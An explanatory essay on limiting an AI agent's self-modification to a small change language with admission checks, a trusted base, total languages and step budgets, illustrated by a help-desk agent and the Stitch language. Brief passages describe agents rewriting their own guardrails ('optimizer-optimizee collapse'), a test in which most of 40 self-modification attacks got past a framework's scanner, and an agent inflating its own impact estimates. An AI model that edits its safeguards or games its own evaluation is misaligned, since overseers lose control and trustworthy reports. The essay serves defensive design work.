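# Confining an agent's self-modification to a restricted programming language

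## What it means to confine self-modification to a language

Self-modification means a program changing itself while it runs. In the oldest and narrowest sense, the term covers machine code that overwrites its own instructions. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) studies malware that does this, using ordinary memory-writing instructions to rewrite its code as data. In a wider sense, nearly every computer modifies itself. Sandewall (2003) pointed out in *A Software Architecture for A.I. Systems Based on Self-Modifying Software Individuals* that if all the software on a machine counts as one program, that program changes itself when a new application is installed.

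Developers can control how an agent modifies itself by letting it make changes only in a small language, the *change language*, that they made for this purpose. A single modification written in this language is a *change program*. A separate piece of software, the *interpreter*, reads it and carries it out step by step. The *host system* is the running program being modified, including the parts the agent may not alter.

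The agent here is usually a language model that uses tools. It reads a message, requests a search or a calculation, reads the result and continues. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, carries out its requests and keeps its state between steps. Much of what follows concerns changes to the harness.

### What there is to change

For example, an agent that answers mail at a company's help desk reads a customer's message, looks up information, and either replies or hands the message to a staff member. It can change five kinds of things about itself.

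An agent has settings, such as how many seconds it waits for a search to return. Its prompts are the standing instructions that the harness gives the model every time, along with any notes the agent stores for later. It also has tools, such as a program that looks up an order. Its control code sets the sequence of steps and determines which messages go to a person. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces.

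Researchers classify the parts of an agent that can change in slightly different ways. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow as the four directions in which agents change themselves. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write the agent's state at step *t* as a tuple, (*M*, *C*, *T*, *W*), where *M* stands for the weights, *C* for prompts and memory, *T* for tools and *W* for the executable structure that connects the others. The tuple has no separate element for settings, although they are the easiest part to govern.

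A change language can cover settings completely, because developers can list every value they are willing to allow. For tools and control code, it can offer choices among things that already exist, such as switching on a tool or sending a topic elsewhere. But a new tool is itself a program, and a language rich enough to write one is no longer very small. For prompts, a command can add a paragraph at a fixed place and cap its length, but nobody can tell from the command how the paragraph will affect the model's behaviour.

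The language normally doesn't cover a model's weights. Training adjusts them by computing gradients (the direction in which each number should move to reduce the error), and no readable list of steps describes the result. A change language could include a command that starts a training run, but the command would specify the data and the budget, not the resulting model. Weight changes also cannot be precisely rolled back, Lin and colleagues note, whereas edits to text are reversible. The language can instead safely offer a choice among models that somebody has already trained and tested.

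Leaving the model's weights out of the change language may limit self-modification less than one would expect. *HarnessX* (2026) improves the harness while keeping the model fixed, and interprets earlier research as showing that changes to workflow structure bring larger gains than changes to prompts alone. In *Evo²* (2026), a model proposes edits to the harness and is then trained on the results. A change language around the harness would cover those edits but not the training, which determines what edits the model proposes next. But *Evo²* also reports harness improvements for proprietary models whose weights stay fixed, so some useful self-modification is possible within the part that a language can cover.

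### A help-desk agent with five commands

Suppose the developers of the help-desk agent give it a change language with five commands. Each command takes one argument, which must come from a list of four values.

| Command | Permitted arguments | Effect on the host system |
|---|---|---|
| `set_timeout` | 10, 20, 30, 60 | seconds to wait for a tool before giving up |
| `set_retries` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | further attempts after a failure |
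| `set_model` | small, medium, large, backup | which of four installed models writes the replies |
| `enable_tool` | manual_search, order_lookup, password_reset, refund | switches the named tool on |
| `route_topic` | billing, outages, privacy, complaints | sends messages on that topic to human staff |

That makes twenty possible instructions. The agent starts with a timeout of 10 seconds, no retries, the small model and only `manual_search` switched on, and it answers every topic itself. After a week its logs show that many searches fail because the server is slow, and that customers keep reopening billing questions. The agent writes this change program:

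```
set_timeout(30)
set_retries(2)
route_topic(billing)
```

The program then travels along a fixed path:

```
agent -> change program -> admission check -> interpreter -> host system
                                 |
                                 +-> rejected: the host system stays as it was
```

The *admission check* is the test a change program must pass before it takes effect. Here it can simply confirm that each line consists of a known command and a permitted argument. All three lines pass. The check would have rejected the program if the agent had written `set_timeout(0)`, because 0 is not a permitted argument, or `delete_logs()`, because the language has no such command.

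The interpreter now goes through the lines in order and, for each one, calls a *host function*, an operation of the host system that change programs can use through the interpreter. The first call writes 30 into the timeout field, the second writes 2 into the retry field, and the last marks billing as a topic for staff. Everything else stays the same, so the small model still writes the replies and the refund tool is still off. A search that never returns used to delay a customer by 10 seconds and now delays them by 90 (three attempts of 30 seconds each). This may or may not be an improvement, because passing the check means only that the developers allow the change.

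Lin and colleagues describe a similar route in five stages: Bootstrap, where developers configure the initial system; Propose; Evaluate; Commit; and Serve, where the changed agent goes back to work. Their Evaluate stage scores candidate changes by how well they perform, and they warn that scoring on task performance alone may discard the variants that preserve safety. The admission check tests only whether a change is permitted, so a design will probably need both.

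*Authority* is the set of effects a program can cause. A help-desk change program has authority over only five parts of the configuration, so no sequence of the five commands can mail a customer. A common way to enforce such a limit is a *capability token*, an unforgeable value that a program must have to request a given effect. The host function that writes to the configuration might require such a token. The host system gives the token to the interpreter at start-up, and a change program cannot produce one because the language contains only the words in the table.

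The *trusted base* is the code that must be correct for the restriction to hold and that the agent must not be able to change. For the help desk, it includes the interpreter, the admission check, the host functions and the lists of permitted arguments. The lists are easy to forget, but if the agent could add an entry to the list of tools, it could then switch on whatever it had added, and the other four lists would offer little protection.

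Sandewall gave this arrangement a compact mathematical form two decades ago. Sandewall defines a "self-modification machine" as five things, (*C*, *I*, *S*, *W*, *w*₀): a command language *C*, an interpreter *I*, a set *S* of possible system states, a set *W* of working states (the scratch memory of a computation) and an initial working state *w*₀. The interpreter is a mapping

*I* : *C* × *S* × *W* → *S* × *W*,

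so each command takes the current system and scratch memory and yields a new pair. Running a whole program *p* on a system *s*, starting from *w*₀ and throwing the scratch memory away at the end, gives *J*(*p*, *s*), the changed system. In the example *s* is the old configuration, *p* is the three lines above and *J*(*p*, *s*) is the new configuration. Because *J* is a function, anyone holding *p* and *s* can work out the result beforehand, on a copy, without touching the live system.

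In the definition, the interpreter is separate from the states it acts on. Sandewall's working system separated them less strictly. One of its commands loads program modules written in Lisp, the general-purpose language it is built on, and the Lisp files are in the same file tree that the commands operate on. That suited his purpose of building software that could last and change for years, but it would break confinement, because a command that runs arbitrary Lisp can do anything Lisp can.

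A change language confines self-modification only if there are changes its commands cannot express. Having an interpreter is not enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an "edit script" as a list of replacements, each of which specifies a block of the program, an offset, a number of symbols to remove and a string to insert. The script is data that an editor function interprets, so the two have the same form as a change program and its interpreter. But the inserted string can be any string, so an edit script can turn a block of code into any other text.

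### The trouble with ordinary code

An agent could instead write its changes in a normal programming language. Such languages are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can express any computation, and no general method can decide for every program whether it will halt. An agent could use one to write a better search routine, but also to wipe the order database or switch off its own logging, and no test can reliably distinguish improvements from damage for every program. The help-desk language, by contrast, is a *total language*, one in which every valid program finishes. It has no loops, so a three-line program ends after three steps, provided that the host functions return.

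There is a serious case for leaving self-modification unrestricted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names open-endedness as an advantage of self-modifying agents, which can keep improving without the limits of a fixed algorithm and can edit even the procedure that makes the modifications. *Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (2026) defines a class of systems that generate source code for at least one of their own subsystems and use it while running. Their appeal is that they do immediately, and at lower cost, work that normally waits for developers. The help-desk agent, by contrast, could never discover that it should send several searches together, because it has no command for that.

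*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) observes that software engineers avoid self-modifying code because they cannot control it, predict its behaviour or statically analyse it (establish its properties without running it). "Cannot" is a little too strong for static analysis. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* extends a standard mathematical model of programs, which could not represent an instruction that rewrites instructions, and its tool analysed several pieces of self-modifying malware. The field that embraces self-modifying code is artificial life. In systems like Tierra and Avida, simulated organisms are programs that copy and alter one another, and one that ruins itself does the experimenter little harm.

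How a program changes itself also affects how much anyone can check. *Reflection and Hyper-Programming in Persistent Programming Systems* (2010) distinguishes altering the data structure that represents a running program, altering its compiled code, and generating new code that the program then takes in. Direct alteration is very flexible but allows little verification unless something constrains the permitted updates. If the new code is generated separately, a checker can inspect it before it runs. A change language uses this check and also constrains the permitted updates.

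Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because they may be able to edit their own safeguards. Lin and colleagues call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse". Once an agent can rewrite its own architecture, a guardrail or permission check inside that architecture becomes one more component to optimise. They tested 40 attacks on the self-modification route of Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and its security scanner blocked one. The result shows that having a checker somewhere in the system doesn't guarantee that the agent's changes to itself pass through it. It covers only one scanner in one framework, and it doesn't show that a restricted language would have done better.

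### Changes, actions and the place where code runs

Three kinds of restriction are easy to confuse. A change language restricts the changes an agent makes to itself. Other mechanisms, such as a rule that no refund may exceed 50 euros, restrict the actions it takes in the world. A *sandbox*, such as a container, is an enclosure that limits which files, network hosts and resources running code can reach, whatever language the code is in.

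None of these restrictions can replace the others. A help-desk agent with a flawless change language can still send a customer a wrong answer, because replying to mail doesn't modify the agent and so never passes through the interpreter. A limit on refunds doesn't stop the agent from rewriting its own prompt. An agent in a tight sandbox can still rewrite its whole harness if the harness files are inside the sandbox.

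They do interact, though, as `enable_tool(refund)` shows. Running this command changes the agent without paying anyone. But this one-word change to the configuration lets the agent pay refunds, which it could not do before, and the developers then depend on the 50-euro rule to limit the harm. So a change language for this agent can be no safer than the actions that its most permissive command makes possible.

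### An early statement of the balance

Before the current wave of self-modifying agents, *Curb your self-modifying code* (Christen, 2022) described the general problem of controlling such code as "a balancing act" between allowing as much freedom as possible, so as not to exclude good solutions, and restricting it enough to avoid security problems and invalid code. Christen's prototype allowed modifications only within specific regions of the program. It also controlled specific transitions between code and data, the points at which a value becomes part of the program text or a result comes back out of it. The guidance on what to modify came from what he calls the allagmatic method, a framework for modelling complex systems that draws on the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Alfred North Whitehead. He also saw an analogy with gene regulation.

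*Self-Modifying Code in Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems* (Christen, 2022), a separate paper from the same year, describes a related prototype in more detail. It aims for open-ended evolution, meaning computer models that keep producing novelty. It proposes a general layer of the model that the code may not modify and a more concrete layer that it may. The vocabulary for new code is a subset of the programming language C#. It includes keywords, operators, punctuation and invented numbered names for variables, but excludes the large .NET library through which C# programs normally access files and networks. The program draws two to eight of these words at random, strings them together and tries to compile the result. If the fragment compiles, it goes into a store that later fragments can borrow from.

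The prototype passes a value from the running program into the generated text by replacing a variable's name with its current value. It gets a result back by running the text and capturing what would have appeared on the screen.

A run of one million attempts produced variable declarations, empty pairs of braces and combinations of the two. In the later journal version, *System Metamodeling of Open-Ended Evolution Implemented with Self-Modifying Code*, Christen reports several such runs. Each produced some valid code, but most of the output was invalid, which he finds unsurprising because nothing steered the choice of words. None of his examples could have harmed anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the restriction would hold against harmful code.

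Christen chose a vocabulary that would not limit the generated code and required it to be Turing-complete. The keyword list even includes `unsafe`, which lets a C# program handle memory directly if the compiler settings permit it. Leaving out the library does reduce the code's authority, but the acceptance test checks only whether the code compiles, so it would not reject a program for erasing a disk. The paper also describes a more restrictive design that supplies a different set of words for each building block, such as Boolean operations for Boolean fields and arithmetic for numerical ones. This is much closer to the help-desk language with its five lists, but Christen only describes how it could be built, and the million random attempts did not use it.

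## Choosing which changes the language can express

Developers could give the help desk agent less than its five commands, such as a file of values to fill in, or much more, up to a full programming language. A more powerful language lets the agent express more changes, but usually makes it harder to tell beforehand what a change program will do. *Expressive power of higher-order types or life without cons* removes features from a programming language one at a time and works out which problems the remaining "minilanguages" can still solve.

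### Values and fixed operations

The bottom rung is a settings file. To deal with the slow search server, the agent writes two lines:

```
timeout = 30
retries = 2
```

The host system reads the values and adopts them. There is no sequence of steps to check, so the admission check only has to compare each value with a list. Two values that are harmless separately can still be harmful together. A customer's longest wait is the timeout multiplied by the number of attempts, so with a 60-second timeout and three retries (four attempts), a customer can wait up to four minutes. There are only sixteen pairs, so a developer who wants no wait above two minutes can check them all and exclude the two that exceed it (60 seconds with two retries, and 60 seconds with three).

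The next level up is a fixed list of operations, like the five commands. Such a list can allow a change without allowing its reversal. The help-desk language has a command that hands a topic to staff but none that takes it back, so once the agent has run `route_topic(complaints)`, only a developer can return complaints to it. In a settings file, an agent that can write `complaints = staff` can presumably also write `complaints = agent`.

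With twenty possible instructions, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 programs of one to three steps. Developers can test them all on a copy of the host system in about a day if each test takes ten seconds.

Much of that day would be spent on repetition, because different programs often produce the same configuration. Setting the timeout and then the retries has the same result as setting them in the opposite order, and `set_timeout(10)` leaves the starting configuration unchanged. From that configuration, the 8,420 programs lead to only 568 different configurations, counting the unchanged one. There are about 10¹³ programs of ten steps, but a program of any length must end in one of 8,192 configurations. This is because there are only four possible timeouts, four retry counts, four models, eight sets of tools (manual search is always on) and sixteen sets of topics, and 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 16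 = 8,192.

A developer can therefore list all 2,048 configurations in which the refund tool is on while the agent answers complaints without staff, and forbid them if they look unwise. The list doesn't show what the small model would write to an angry customer in such a configuration, so somebody has to test that on real mail.

Language models also seem to write small languages well. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an essay on domain-specific languages (small languages made for one purpose), observes that a few examples in the prompt are often enough for a model to produce correct syntax, because there are few ways to say the same thing. A validator can then reject a mistake with a message the model can act on. If the help-desk agent writes `set_timeout(45)`, the validator can reply that the timeout must be 10, 20, 30 or 60, and the agent can correct the line without human help.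 The essay's evidence is a practitioner's experience, not measurement. The essay also concedes that the leading models have already seen its main examples in training, and it leaves open how weaker models would cope with a language that is new to them, as a change language would be to every model.

The essay's longest example also shows how a language with a small vocabulary can still allow arbitrary code. Tickloom, a framework for testing distributed systems, has a small language for describing failures, whose phrases are ordinary Java method calls. The Java compiler rejects badly formed scenarios, which is enough for the essay's purposes. But a scenario can contain fragments of Java, for instance to specify which response a reader should get. An agent that wrote its changes in such a language could insert any Java code there unless a further check prevented this.

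### Scripts, and the example of Stitch

A script combines operations. It can look at a measurement, choose between commands, and wait to see what happened. The help-desk agent might write:

```
set_timeout(30)
wait one day
if more than 5% of searches still fail:
    set_retries(2)
```

The result is still one of the 8,192 configurations, but it depends on the next day's traffic, so a reviewer can no longer predict which one. The reviewer can still easily follow both branches and see that each is acceptable.

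Stitch is the fullest example of such a language in self-adaptive software. It belongs to Rainbow, a Carnegie Mellon University framework for making an existing system adapt while it runs. Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) argued for placing the adaptation mechanism outside the system it adjusts, so that engineers can write down their strategies explicitly. They also wanted the infrastructure to be reusable, because building monitoring and problem detection afresh for every system would cost too much. A later journal paper, *Stitch* (Cheng and Garlan, 2012), is about the language itself.

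A standard example is Znn.com, an imitation news site. In the version that the Hasso Plattner Institute hosts for other researchers, a load balancer spreads visitors over a pool of servers. When traffic surges, the site can switch on more servers or serve plainer pages. More servers cost more money and plainer pages reduce "content fidelity", so the site must trade off both against performance.

The smallest unit in Stitch is the *operator*, a single action that the running system offers. Lecture slides by Garlan (2017) list operators such as `removeServer` and `setFidelity` alongside the short scripts, such as `deactivateServer.pl`, that carry them out on the real machines. Operators correspond to the help desk's host functions.

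A *tactic* wraps one or more operators in a condition, which says when the tactic makes sense, and an effect, which says what should be true afterwards. In simplified notation, a tactic for Znn.com could look like this:

```
tactic addServer
    condition: some visitor waits longer than 2 seconds,
               and at least one server is unused
    action:    activate one unused server
    effect:    unused servers afterwards = unused servers before - 1
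```

The help-desk language has no equivalent of the last line, which states the tactic's expected effect. `set_timeout(30)` sets a number without specifying what should happen as a result. The host system can check a stated effect against what happened. If the number of unused servers hasn't fallen, the tactic failed, even if the script reported success.

It is easy to confuse a tactic's effect with a solution to the problem. For example, a server may start properly while visitors are still waiting. CMU ABLE, the research group that maintains Rainbow, encountered a similar issue when it changed how long Stitch waits for an effect. Under the new rules, one strategy for a system with too few replicas would wait 30 seconds for its tactic's effect and then finish, which its author probably hadn't intended. The group recommends ending that branch only when the shortage is over. It also warns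 that the new rules are not backward compatible, so a strategy can behave differently after an update even if its text hasn't changed.

A *strategy* arranges tactics in a decision tree. Each branch has a condition, and what the system observes after one tactic determines which branch it takes next:

```
strategy serversFirst
    if visitors wait too long: addServer, then allow 30 seconds
        if waits are now acceptable: done
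        if visitors still wait too long: usePlainPages, then allow 30 seconds
            if waits are now acceptable: done
            otherwise: give up and report failure
```

An engineer can examine each of the three ways this tree can end. The tree resembles how a human operator would follow a runbook, trying the mild remedy first and checking the graphs before trying the harsher one.

Several strategies often fit the same problem, so Rainbow runs the one with the highest expected *utility*, a number that expresses how desirable an outcome is. Rainbow calculates this number for each strategy from annotations that engineers write (Garlan, 2016). The annotations state the expected impact of each tactic on each quality, how long the effect takes to appear, how likely each branch is, and the engineers' preferences over the qualities.

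Suppose the alternative to the strategy above is one that switches to plain pages at once. Let all scores run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and assume that both strategies restore the speed of the site completely, so that both score 1 there. Plain pages score 0.4 for fidelity and full pages 1. An extra server lowers the cost score from 0.9 to 0.5. If adding a server is enough in 70% of cases, the expected fidelity of the servers-first strategy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The overall score is a weighted sum:

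| Strategy | Speed | Fidelity | Cost | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| servers first | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| plain pages at once | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

A publisher who cares about its pages gets the extra server, and one who is short of money gets the plain pages. Neither had to rewrite a strategy. (The numbers here are invented, and Rainbow's own calculation has more parts.)

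In Rainbow, engineers write the strategies and estimate their impact, and the running system only chooses among the strategies. If an agent wrote the strategies, letting it also supply the estimates would be risky, because an over-optimistic estimate would put its own proposal at the top of the ranking. The weights and impact estimates would then belong in the trusted base, along with the help desk's lists of permitted arguments.

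Cheng, Garlan and Schmerl (2009), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the Rainbow self-adaptive system*, tested Rainbow on Znn.com for how well it maintained quality under changing conditions, its run-time overhead, and the engineering effort it required. In the summary at the Hasso Plattner Institute, the team reports that Rainbow was more effective than basic manual configuration and had low overhead. They had hypothesized an overhead of 1 to 2% of resources such as processor time. "Effective" here means reaching a high utility, which is also what Rainbow selects for. The comparison therefore shows that Rainbow did better on its stated goal than the manual setup did, but not whether that goal was the right one.

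The summary at the Hasso Plattner Institute also lists two hypotheses: adding a new objective should take days of work, and adding a strategy already shown to work should require at worst a quick restart of Rainbow. The difference makes sense because a new objective needs an impact estimate for every tactic, whereas a new strategy can reuse tactics that already have estimates.

Huber, Van Hoorn and colleagues (2012) built S/T/A (strategies, tactics and actions), a language with the same kind of layering as Stitch. They complained that, even in approaches based on models of the architecture, knowledge of how to adapt usually stayed inside procedures written for one system.

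### What no checker can decide

Languages more expressive than the scripts let the agent define its own computations. Developers who use such languages encounter two theorems that people often cite as proof that checking programs is hopeless.

The first concerns halting. Suppose a procedure `halts(p, x)` always returns a correct yes or no on whether program `p` finishes on input `x`. Then one could write a program `contrary(p)` that calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops if `halts` returns yes and finishes if `halts` returns no. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

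Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what a program does. It covers any property that depends on a program's behaviour, as opposed to the wording of its text, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the question whether a change program ever switches on refunds. Given any computation `p` that doesn't itself touch the tools, write a new program:

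```
run p
enable_tool(refund)
```

This program switches on refunds if and only if `p` finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program switches on refunds would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorems rule out a single procedure that accepts every program in a Turing-complete language, always gives an answer, and is never wrong. A developer can still prove that a particular program halts, as programmers routinely do for loops that count to ten. A checker can also be right about every program in a restricted language. For the five-command language, it only has to look for the line `enable_tool(refund)`.

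A checker for a full language can be reliable if it may return "unknown" and the host system treats that as a refusal. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, its facility for running small added programs inside the operating system, and as a result rejects some harmless programs. Questions about a program's text also remain decidable however expressive the language is. If change programs can name a tool only by writing its name out in full, a program that doesn't contain the word `refund` can't call the refund tool, even in a language with unlimited loops.

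### Useful programs that always finish

A total language avoids the halting problem because all its programs finish, but it may express too little. Turner (2006) explains in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that any language that can express every computation must also allow programs that run forever. A total language must therefore leave out some programs that would have finished.

A total language can't express its own interpreter. If it could, it could also express the function *f*(*n*) = *h*(*n*)(*n*) + 1, where *h*(*n*) is the *n*th program in a numbered list of all the language's programs that turn a number into a number. This function runs program *n* on its own number and adds one. It would itself be in the list, at some number *k*, but then *f*(*k*) = *h*(*k*)(*k*) = *f*(*k*) − 1, which is impossible.

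A total language cannot express its own interpreter, but this hardly matters for a change language, because the interpreter belongs to the host system and developers can write it in any general-purpose language. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) makes a similar point about programming in general. A slightly stronger total language can express the interpreter of a weaker one, and so on upwards. A total language can also express its own compiler, which is more useful in practice.

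In that paper, Turner proposed a small functional language (one in which programs consist of mathematical functions) simple enough for first-year students. It has three restrictions. Every built-in operation must return a result for every input, so even 0 / 0 has a value, which Turner sets to 0. A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as input, because such types let endless loops back in unnoticed. Finally, a function that calls itself must do so on a smaller part of its input. For example, a function on lists may call itself on everything after the list's first element, and a function on the number *n* + 1 may call itself on *n*. The compiler can check this third restriction from the program's text, so the programmer doesn't have to supply a proof.

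The help-desk agent could use such a language to space out its searches. After every failure, it would wait twice as long for the next attempt:

```
wait(0)     = 10
wait(n + 1) = 2 * wait(n)
```

The first attempt gets 10 seconds, and the three retries get 20, 40 and 80. No combination of the five commands can express this, because they set one timeout for all attempts. Yet a checker can easily verify that `wait` finishes, because each call passes on a number one smaller than it received.

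Turner estimated that around 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already have the required form. Many of the others can be made to fit by using another data structure. The sorting algorithm quicksort breaks the rule, but a version that first arranges the items in a tree obeys it and makes exactly the same comparisons. The rule also forbids a fast method for computing powers that halves the exponent at each step, so Turner rewrote it to go through the exponent's binary digits instead.

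Letting functions take other functions as arguments also makes the language more powerful. By a 1958 result of Kurt Gödel, the language can then express every function on the natural numbers that is provably total from the usual axioms of arithmetic, which is far more than an agent is likely to need for its retry policy.

The 80% figure is Turner's impression, not a measurement, and it refers to textbook algorithms rather than changes that agents make to themselves. I would guess that those changes favour his case, since they are mostly short. Turner acknowledged some awkward examples. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor is hard to formulate naturally, and the well-known sieve for finding prime numbers needs an explicit bound on the distance from one prime to the next.

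A crude method also works whenever the programmer can compute in advance a bound on the number of steps an algorithm needs. The programmer gives the function an extra numeric argument, sets it to that bound, and subtracts one at each call. Turner says this "wins no prizes for elegance", but it shows that the remaining algorithms are usually inconvenient to write in a total language and seldom impossible.

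Programs that are supposed to run forever, such as an operating system or a help-desk agent that keeps taking in mail, raise a different difficulty. Turner addressed it by separating finite data from potentially endless streams, which he called *codata*. A function on a stream need not end, but it must keep producing output. Turner (2004), *Total Functional Programming*, the later and better-known version of his proposal, keeps this distinction at its centre. Designers of a change language may need codata only if the agent can rewrite its own loop. The loop is endless, but a change to the agent should come to an end, so finite data is enough for changes that leave the loop alone.

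### Finishing without being cheap

That a program finishes says nothing about when. Three nested loops of 1,000 rounds each take a billion steps:

```
repeat 1000 times:
    repeat 1000 times:
        repeat 1000 times:
            search the manual
```

If a search takes one second, this program ends after nearly 32 years. It meets every requirement of a total language.

Loops aren't even necessary. Suppose the language lets an agent give a name to a sequence of commands and use that name later. Forty short definitions are enough to cause trouble:

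```
d1  = d0; d0
d2  = d1; d1
...
d40 = d39; d39
```

Here `d0` is any single command. Each definition uses the previous one twice, so `d1` stands for two copies, `d2` for four, and `d40` for 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹² copies. No definition refers to itself, so banning recursion doesn't prevent this. The "billion laughs" attack exploits the same weakness in XML, a common format for structured data.

Both examples are easy to catch before they run. The checker multiplies the bounds of the nested loops, or works out the length of each definition from the length of the previous one, and rejects the program if the result is above a limit. For `d40` this takes forty doublings, without expanding any definitions. Checking gets harder once programs can define functions over data, as in Turner's language. That language includes Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and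 2 is a 19,729-digit number, too large for any computer to count up to one by one.

A less obvious remedy from theory is to restrict what programs can build and leave recursion unrestricted. *Expressive power of higher-order types* considers programs that can read their input but can't construct new data or pass functions to one another. Even with unrestricted recursion, such programs can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the programs may also pass functions as arguments, the limit rises to exponential time. The result limits which problems the language can solve, but a single program may still solve an easy problem inefficiently. It suggests that designers should examine data structures and function arguments as closely as loops.

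### A full language with a step limit

At the top of the ladder the agent writes in a Turing-complete language, and the interpreter counts. The help-desk agent could now write a search routine that keeps trying:

```
while there is no useful result:
    reword the question
    search again
```

Nobody can say whether this loop ends, because that depends on the manual and the customer. A limit of 10,000 steps guarantees that it ends, so the language together with its limit is technically total. But the interpreter may stop this program at any point, whereas a program in Turner's language always runs to its last line. If a change program switches on refunds and reaches the limit before it hands complaints to staff, the agent is left with half a change unless the interpreter discards all of it. Turner's countdown method at least requires the programmer to specify what the function returns when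 the counter reaches zero.

The top two rungs are not sharply separated. McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* shows how to write unrestricted recursive definitions inside a total language by treating each recursive call as a request. The definition specifies the calls but not how they are carried out. In a self-modifying agent, the host system could answer these requests up to a budget and then refuse. The change program would still be a finite description that always yields something, and the agent could not control how long it runs.

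Whether a step limit makes a full language acceptable depends a good deal on when the code runs. If a program runs once, on a configuration the developers already have, they can easily predict its effect by running it on a copy for at most 10,000 steps and looking at the result. This works however tangled the program is, as long as it reads nothing that will differ in the live run. But the search routine above, once installed, will run on every future message, and developers can test it only on a sample, such as last week's mail. For code that stays in the agent, the lower rungs are much more useful, because a checker can establish facts that hold for every message.

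Developers who find their language too weak can often add an operation without moving to a more powerful kind of language. The help-desk agent had no way to discover that it should send several searches together. A full programming language would give it a way, but so would a sixth command, `set_parallel_searches`, with the arguments 1, 2, 4 and 8, though a person would have to think of parallel searches first. With this command, the agent could reach four times as many configurations, 32,768 in all, and a developer could still list them all.

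## How the interpreter runs a change

Whatever a change language can express, its interpreter has the same few jobs. It turns text into instructions, looks up what each name refers to, carries the instructions out, and then either adopts the result or throws it away. The help-desk agent's first change program is short enough to follow all the way through:

```
set_timeout(30)
set_retries(2)
route_topic(billing)
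```

### From text to a new configuration

The program arrives as a string of characters. *Parsing* splits the string into names, numbers and brackets and groups them by the grammar of the language. The result is a small data structure:

```
[ (set_timeout, 30), (set_retries, 2), (route_topic, billing) ]
```

A program with a missing bracket fails during parsing. The admission check and the interpreter should both work from the same parsed structure. If each had its own parser, the two might read an oddly written line differently, and the interpreter could run something that never passed the check.

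Then the interpreter resolves the names using a table of five entries. Each entry links a command to a host function and to the four arguments that the developers permit. For a language this small, parsing and lookup are the whole admission check.

During *evaluation*, the interpreter calls the host function for each of the three pairs in order. It is safer for these functions to write to a draft, a copy of the configuration that the running agent doesn't use yet, than to the live configuration. Writing directly to the live configuration is simpler, but if the third call fails, the agent carries on with a new timeout and retry count and the old routing, a combination nobody requested. Once all three calls have succeeded, the host system *commits* the change by replacing the live configuration with the draft in a single operation. If anything goes wrong, it *aborts* by deleting the draft.

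Deleting the draft is enough to undo an aborted change because these host functions only write to the draft. A host function that sent an e-mail or started a training run would take effect immediately, and a later abort could not reverse it. Developers can avoid this by having such a function only record the request in the draft, so the host system acts on it after the commit.

### A budget for steps

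Programs made of the five commands always end, but a language with loops needs a counter. Write the state of a running program as three things, (*p*, *s*, *n*): the instructions still to run, the draft configuration, and the number of steps left. Let f_c be the host function for command c. The rules for plain commands are then:

```
(c; p,  s,  n)  ->  (p,  f_c(s),  n - 1)    if n is at least 1
(c; p,  s,  0)  ->  abort
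(end,   s,  n)  ->  commit s
```

The first line means that the interpreter applies the command to the draft, removes the command from the list and takes one step off the budget. A failing host function also leads to an abort. A loop with test t and body b needs two more rules:

```
(while t: b; p,  s,  n)  ->  (b; while t: b; p,  s,  n - 1)    if t is true
(while t: b; p,  s,  n)  ->  (p,  s,  n - 1)                   if t is false
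```

Both apply only while *n* is at least 1. At 0, the loop aborts, as a command does. Every step lowers *n* by one, so a program that starts with a budget of *N* must commit or abort within *N* steps, provided the host functions return. The loop's test must lower *n* because otherwise a loop with an empty body could run forever.

In Sandewall's notation, the counter would be part of the working state, so the result still depends only on the program and the starting configuration. A developer who runs the program on a copy with the same budget will see it stop at the same instruction.

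Suppose the agent wants to pay refunds, raise the number of retries if searches are failing, and hand complaints to staff. It writes a loop where it should have written a simple condition:

```
enable_tool(refund)
while more than 5% of searches failed last week:
    set_retries(3)
route_topic(complaints)
```

Last week's figure can't change while the program runs, so the loop never ends by itself. If 9% of searches failed and the budget is eight steps, the run goes like this:

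| Steps left | Next instruction | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | `enable_tool(refund)` | refunds on in the draft |
| 7 | test: 9% is above 5% | enter the loop |
| 6 | `set_retries(3)` | 3 retries in the draft |
| 5 | test: 9% is above 5% | go round again |
| 4 | `set_retries(3)` | no difference |
| 3 | test: 9% is above 5% | go round again |
| 2 | `set_retries(3)` | no difference |
| 1 | test: 9% is above 5% | go round again |
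| 0 | `set_retries(3)` | abort, draft deleted |

The live agent never had the refund tool, because the half-finished change existed only in the draft. A larger step budget would only delay the abort, so the interpreter should report which loop used up the steps. The agent then has a good chance of fixing the change by replacing `while` with `if`.

*AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017) used a counter like this for programs generated by a genetic algorithm, which starts from random candidates, scores them, and recombines and mutates the best. The programs were in a language with eight one-character instructions for working on a row of bytes. For example, `,+..` reads a byte, adds one and prints the result twice. Two instructions form a loop, which makes the language Turing-complete.

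Endless loops often appeared in early generations because the algorithm favored high scores even when programs took longer to run. The interpreter therefore stopped any program that exceeded a maximum number of instructions, and a penalty on its score could then make the same loop rarer in later generations. Becker and Gottschlich say the instruction limit is guaranteed to end every infinite loop. It also stops slow programs that were about to finish, since the counter can't distinguish them from infinite loops.

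### When one step is not one unit of work

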